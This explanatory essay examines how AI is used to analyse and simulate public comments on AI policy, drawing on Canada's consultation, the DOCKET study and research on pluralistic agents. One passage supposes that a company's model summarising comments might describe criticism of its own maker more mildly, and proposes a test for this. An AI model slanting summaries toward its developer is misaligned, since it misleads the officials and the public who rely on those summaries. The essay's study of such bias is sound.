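In October 2025, Canada's industry department, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. It received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 people and organisations. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped classify the answers, and staff reviewed the results. Parts of the published report paraphrase or copy the models' output.

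The report gives one measure of accuracy, "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning answers to categories. If that rate held across all the answers, up to 6,460 could be in the wrong category. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the department did not explain how it defined success or disclose its prompts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the errors were random or mostly affected one point of view.

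The department used the same method on 32 reports from its expert task force and published the originals. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared them with the official summary. He found that some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The summary describes "widespread support" for safeguards and regulatory frameworks and leaves out this dispute. Some experts also thought that government contracts would help companies more than grants, which they feared had become counterproductive. The summary recommends both without mentioning that concern.

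This is good evidence that the summary hid disagreements, but weaker evidence that AI was the cause. Officials edited the text, and governments wrote bland summaries long before they had language models. Geist's comparison also relied on AI summaries of the reports, which could contain errors. The department did acknowledge that members of the public were divided between optimism and scepticism about AI.

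Canada deserves credit for publishing the answers as well as the experts' reports, because outsiders can check the summary against those answers. The BetaKit article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the submissions to estimate how common each topic was, a crude method but one that anyone can repeat.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people write a statement together. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups in Britain privately wrote their opinions on divisive subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system chose the draft with the broadest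 predicted support, then revised it after participants criticised it.

More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The human mediators were not professionals, so the study doesn't show that the system would do better than an experienced mediator.

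A statement that everyone accepts may not help a regulator much. A group split between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline could agree that developers should report incidents "promptly", but the agency would still have to choose a number. Later research on "generative social choice" produces several statements that represent different views in proportion to their support, which would preserve more of that disagreement. The method has also started to reach governments. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Washington, D.C.'s technology office used an AI-supported platform for public discussion in 2025.

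### Can models predict what commenters will write?

The best test of whether AI systems can stand in for the public is in *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 42.3 million comments from 44 US agencies. They chose 558 dockets, gave five models the proposed rules and asked how each should change. They then compared the models' answers with 43,371 distinct claims from the real comments.

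The researchers scored which provisions the models discussed, what they claimed about those provisions, how they framed the argument and what style they wrote in. Another model judged whether two claims matched. For each of the four measures, the researchers calculated a model's precision and recall against everything people had written in the docket.

The models were much better at imitating how commenters write than at making the same points. About 65–80% of their writing styles matched those of human commenters, but only 18–30% of their claims matched one that a person had made. Their comments covered most of the provisions that people discussed, but only because they covered 78–99% of the provisions in a proposal, compared with 46% for human commenters.

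GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, made 38% of the claims found in the real comments. When the researchers told it to write as seven kinds of commenter in turn, such as a union or a company, this rose to 60%, mostly because it wrote many more claims. About four in five of its claims still matched nothing in the real comments. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments in other dockets raised the share of its claims that matched real ones from 18% to 25%, a larger gain than from having it write as different commenters. The researchers conclude that the models lack information about what these groups know and want, which an instruction can't supply.

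The researchers also measured whose side the models took. They looked at cases where a model and a commenter addressed the same point and calculated:

agreement = same position / (same position + opposite position)

The results below are for models without personas, and the last row compares real commenters with others in the same docket.

| Who wrote the claims | Group they agreed with most | Group they agreed with least |
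|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |
| Human commenters | Individuals (86%) | Advocacy groups (71%) |

Part of the gap for unions exists because other people often disagree with them too. But about three-quarters of unions' claims concerned safety, compared with only 6% of the models' claims. The models also rarely rejected a proposal. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people. Less than 1% of its claims drew on experience, compared with about 6% of people's.

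Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule makes models write more like lawyers and officials. They warn that a summarising tool with this tendency could reduce 100,000 comments to what a typical lawyer would have told the agency. This is plausible but not yet shown, because they tested models that wrote comments, not models that summarised them.

The scores measure resemblance to real comments, not quality. A claim that no person made could be wrong, trivial or a good argument that everyone missed. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

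### AI agents that speak for people

Anthis and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind, built "pluralistic agents", AI systems that each interview one person and then represent that person in a discussion with other agents. Every agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI system drafts the policy and revises it in response to their arguments.

In the first stage of one study, a language model invented life stories for characters whose ages, genders and jobs matched the US population. AI agents then represented these characters in 1,000 discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents. The characters were satisfied so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real companies and safety groups would hardly have settled so fast, which is a reason to distrust simulated agreement.

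The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable trade-offs, dividing a budget among four priorities such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one its character wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a character wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives each one 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

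In 5,947 discussions, characters had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those based on the four other models. In a real consultation, a trade association that knew which instructions worked and paid for the best model could gain an advantage over a parent who kept the default settings.

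The researchers then recruited 746 Americans from an online survey platform. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to the discussion instead, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

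Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire, and on the 10-point scale the agents closed only a little over half the satisfaction gap. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

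These results show that many people found the process acceptable, but not that agents reach the decisions real people would, because even in the direct discussion all the other speakers were AI agents. A better test would have five people discuss a budget, have agents for five similar people do the same, and compare the results over many groups.

### Can simulation widen participation?

Simulation is most useful before an agency proposes a rule. Officials could ask several models to criticise a draft as a small developer, a hospital and a union, and then check each objection. A valid objection, such as that a 24-hour deadline leaves no time to consult the police, is useful even if it came from a model, because the agency can fix the problem before the public has to point it out.

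A model can't supply a fact that only an affected person knows. If asked to write as an engineer at an AI company, a model might produce an estimate that an incident report takes 60 hours. This could look just like a real engineer's estimate, but it would be a guess rather than a figure based on her team's work. An official who wants the true number still has to ask the companies.

Adding more simulated people does not strengthen the evidence the way adding independent witnesses would. If an agency generates 10,000 comments with one model, the same gap in the model's knowledge can affect all of them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used answers from an international survey of adult skills to build simulated Canadians, who rated 20 policies in Canada's AI strategy. The paper sensibly describes the ratings as accounts of how people might reason, not estimates of Canadian public opinion.

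A simulated person also can't consent to anything. If an agency invents a warehouse worker and records her support for a rule, no real warehouse worker has consented to it. A pluralistic agent is different if a real worker chose it and told it what she wanted. Even then, agreeing to let it speak for her doesn't mean she agrees to every compromise it accepts, so the agency should show her the final text and ask whether she supports it.

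Agents of this kind could help people who have time for a ten-minute interview but not a three-hour hearing, though not people who have never heard of the consultation. They may also run into legal limits, since an agent that commented on every docket for its owner might exceed the ordinary level of participation that California's SB 1159 protects.

### When regulated companies' models read the comments

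An AI company has an interest in how an agency summarises comments on a rule that would bind it. Canada's consultation was about a strategy rather than binding rules, but it shows how this conflict can arise. The government wanted to help Canadian AI companies grow, and a model from one of them, Cohere, was among those used to analyse the responses. Cohere's chief AI officer also sat on the expert task force whose reports were analysed with these models. The Treasury Board's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* describes another consultation that used Microsoft Copilot to help compile submissions, even though Microsoft sells AI to governments.

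None of this shows that a company tampered with a summary. A model could also favour companies unintentionally, if it learned to give legal and economic arguments more weight than personal ones. Officials can test whether a model favours its own maker. They could take 500 comments that criticise OpenAI, make a copy of the set with Google's name in place of OpenAI's, and have both companies' models classify both sets. If OpenAI's model described the criticism as milder only when it was about OpenAI, the agency would have good reason not to use that model.

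Using several companies' models, as Canada did, helps if each model is biased towards its maker, but helps less when all the companies want the same thing, such as lower penalties. An agency could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. The model's developer might still have an interest in the rule, but couldn't change the model halfway through the consultation. The agency would also avoid sending one developer's trade secrets to a rival's servers.

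Another option is to have people read the comments. After its consultation on AI and copyright drew about 11,500 responses, the British government promised that a person would read every one without AI or other automated tools. DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that about 80 officials read them, an average of roughly 144 each. Over 3,000 responses were based on templates.

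Dockets on frontier AI may often be small enough for an official to read in full. One official spending half an hour on each submission could read the roughly 530 sent to NIST on securing AI agents in 265 hours, or about seven working weeks. If a campaign added 20,000 copies of a letter, simple matching software could group them without any AI company's model.
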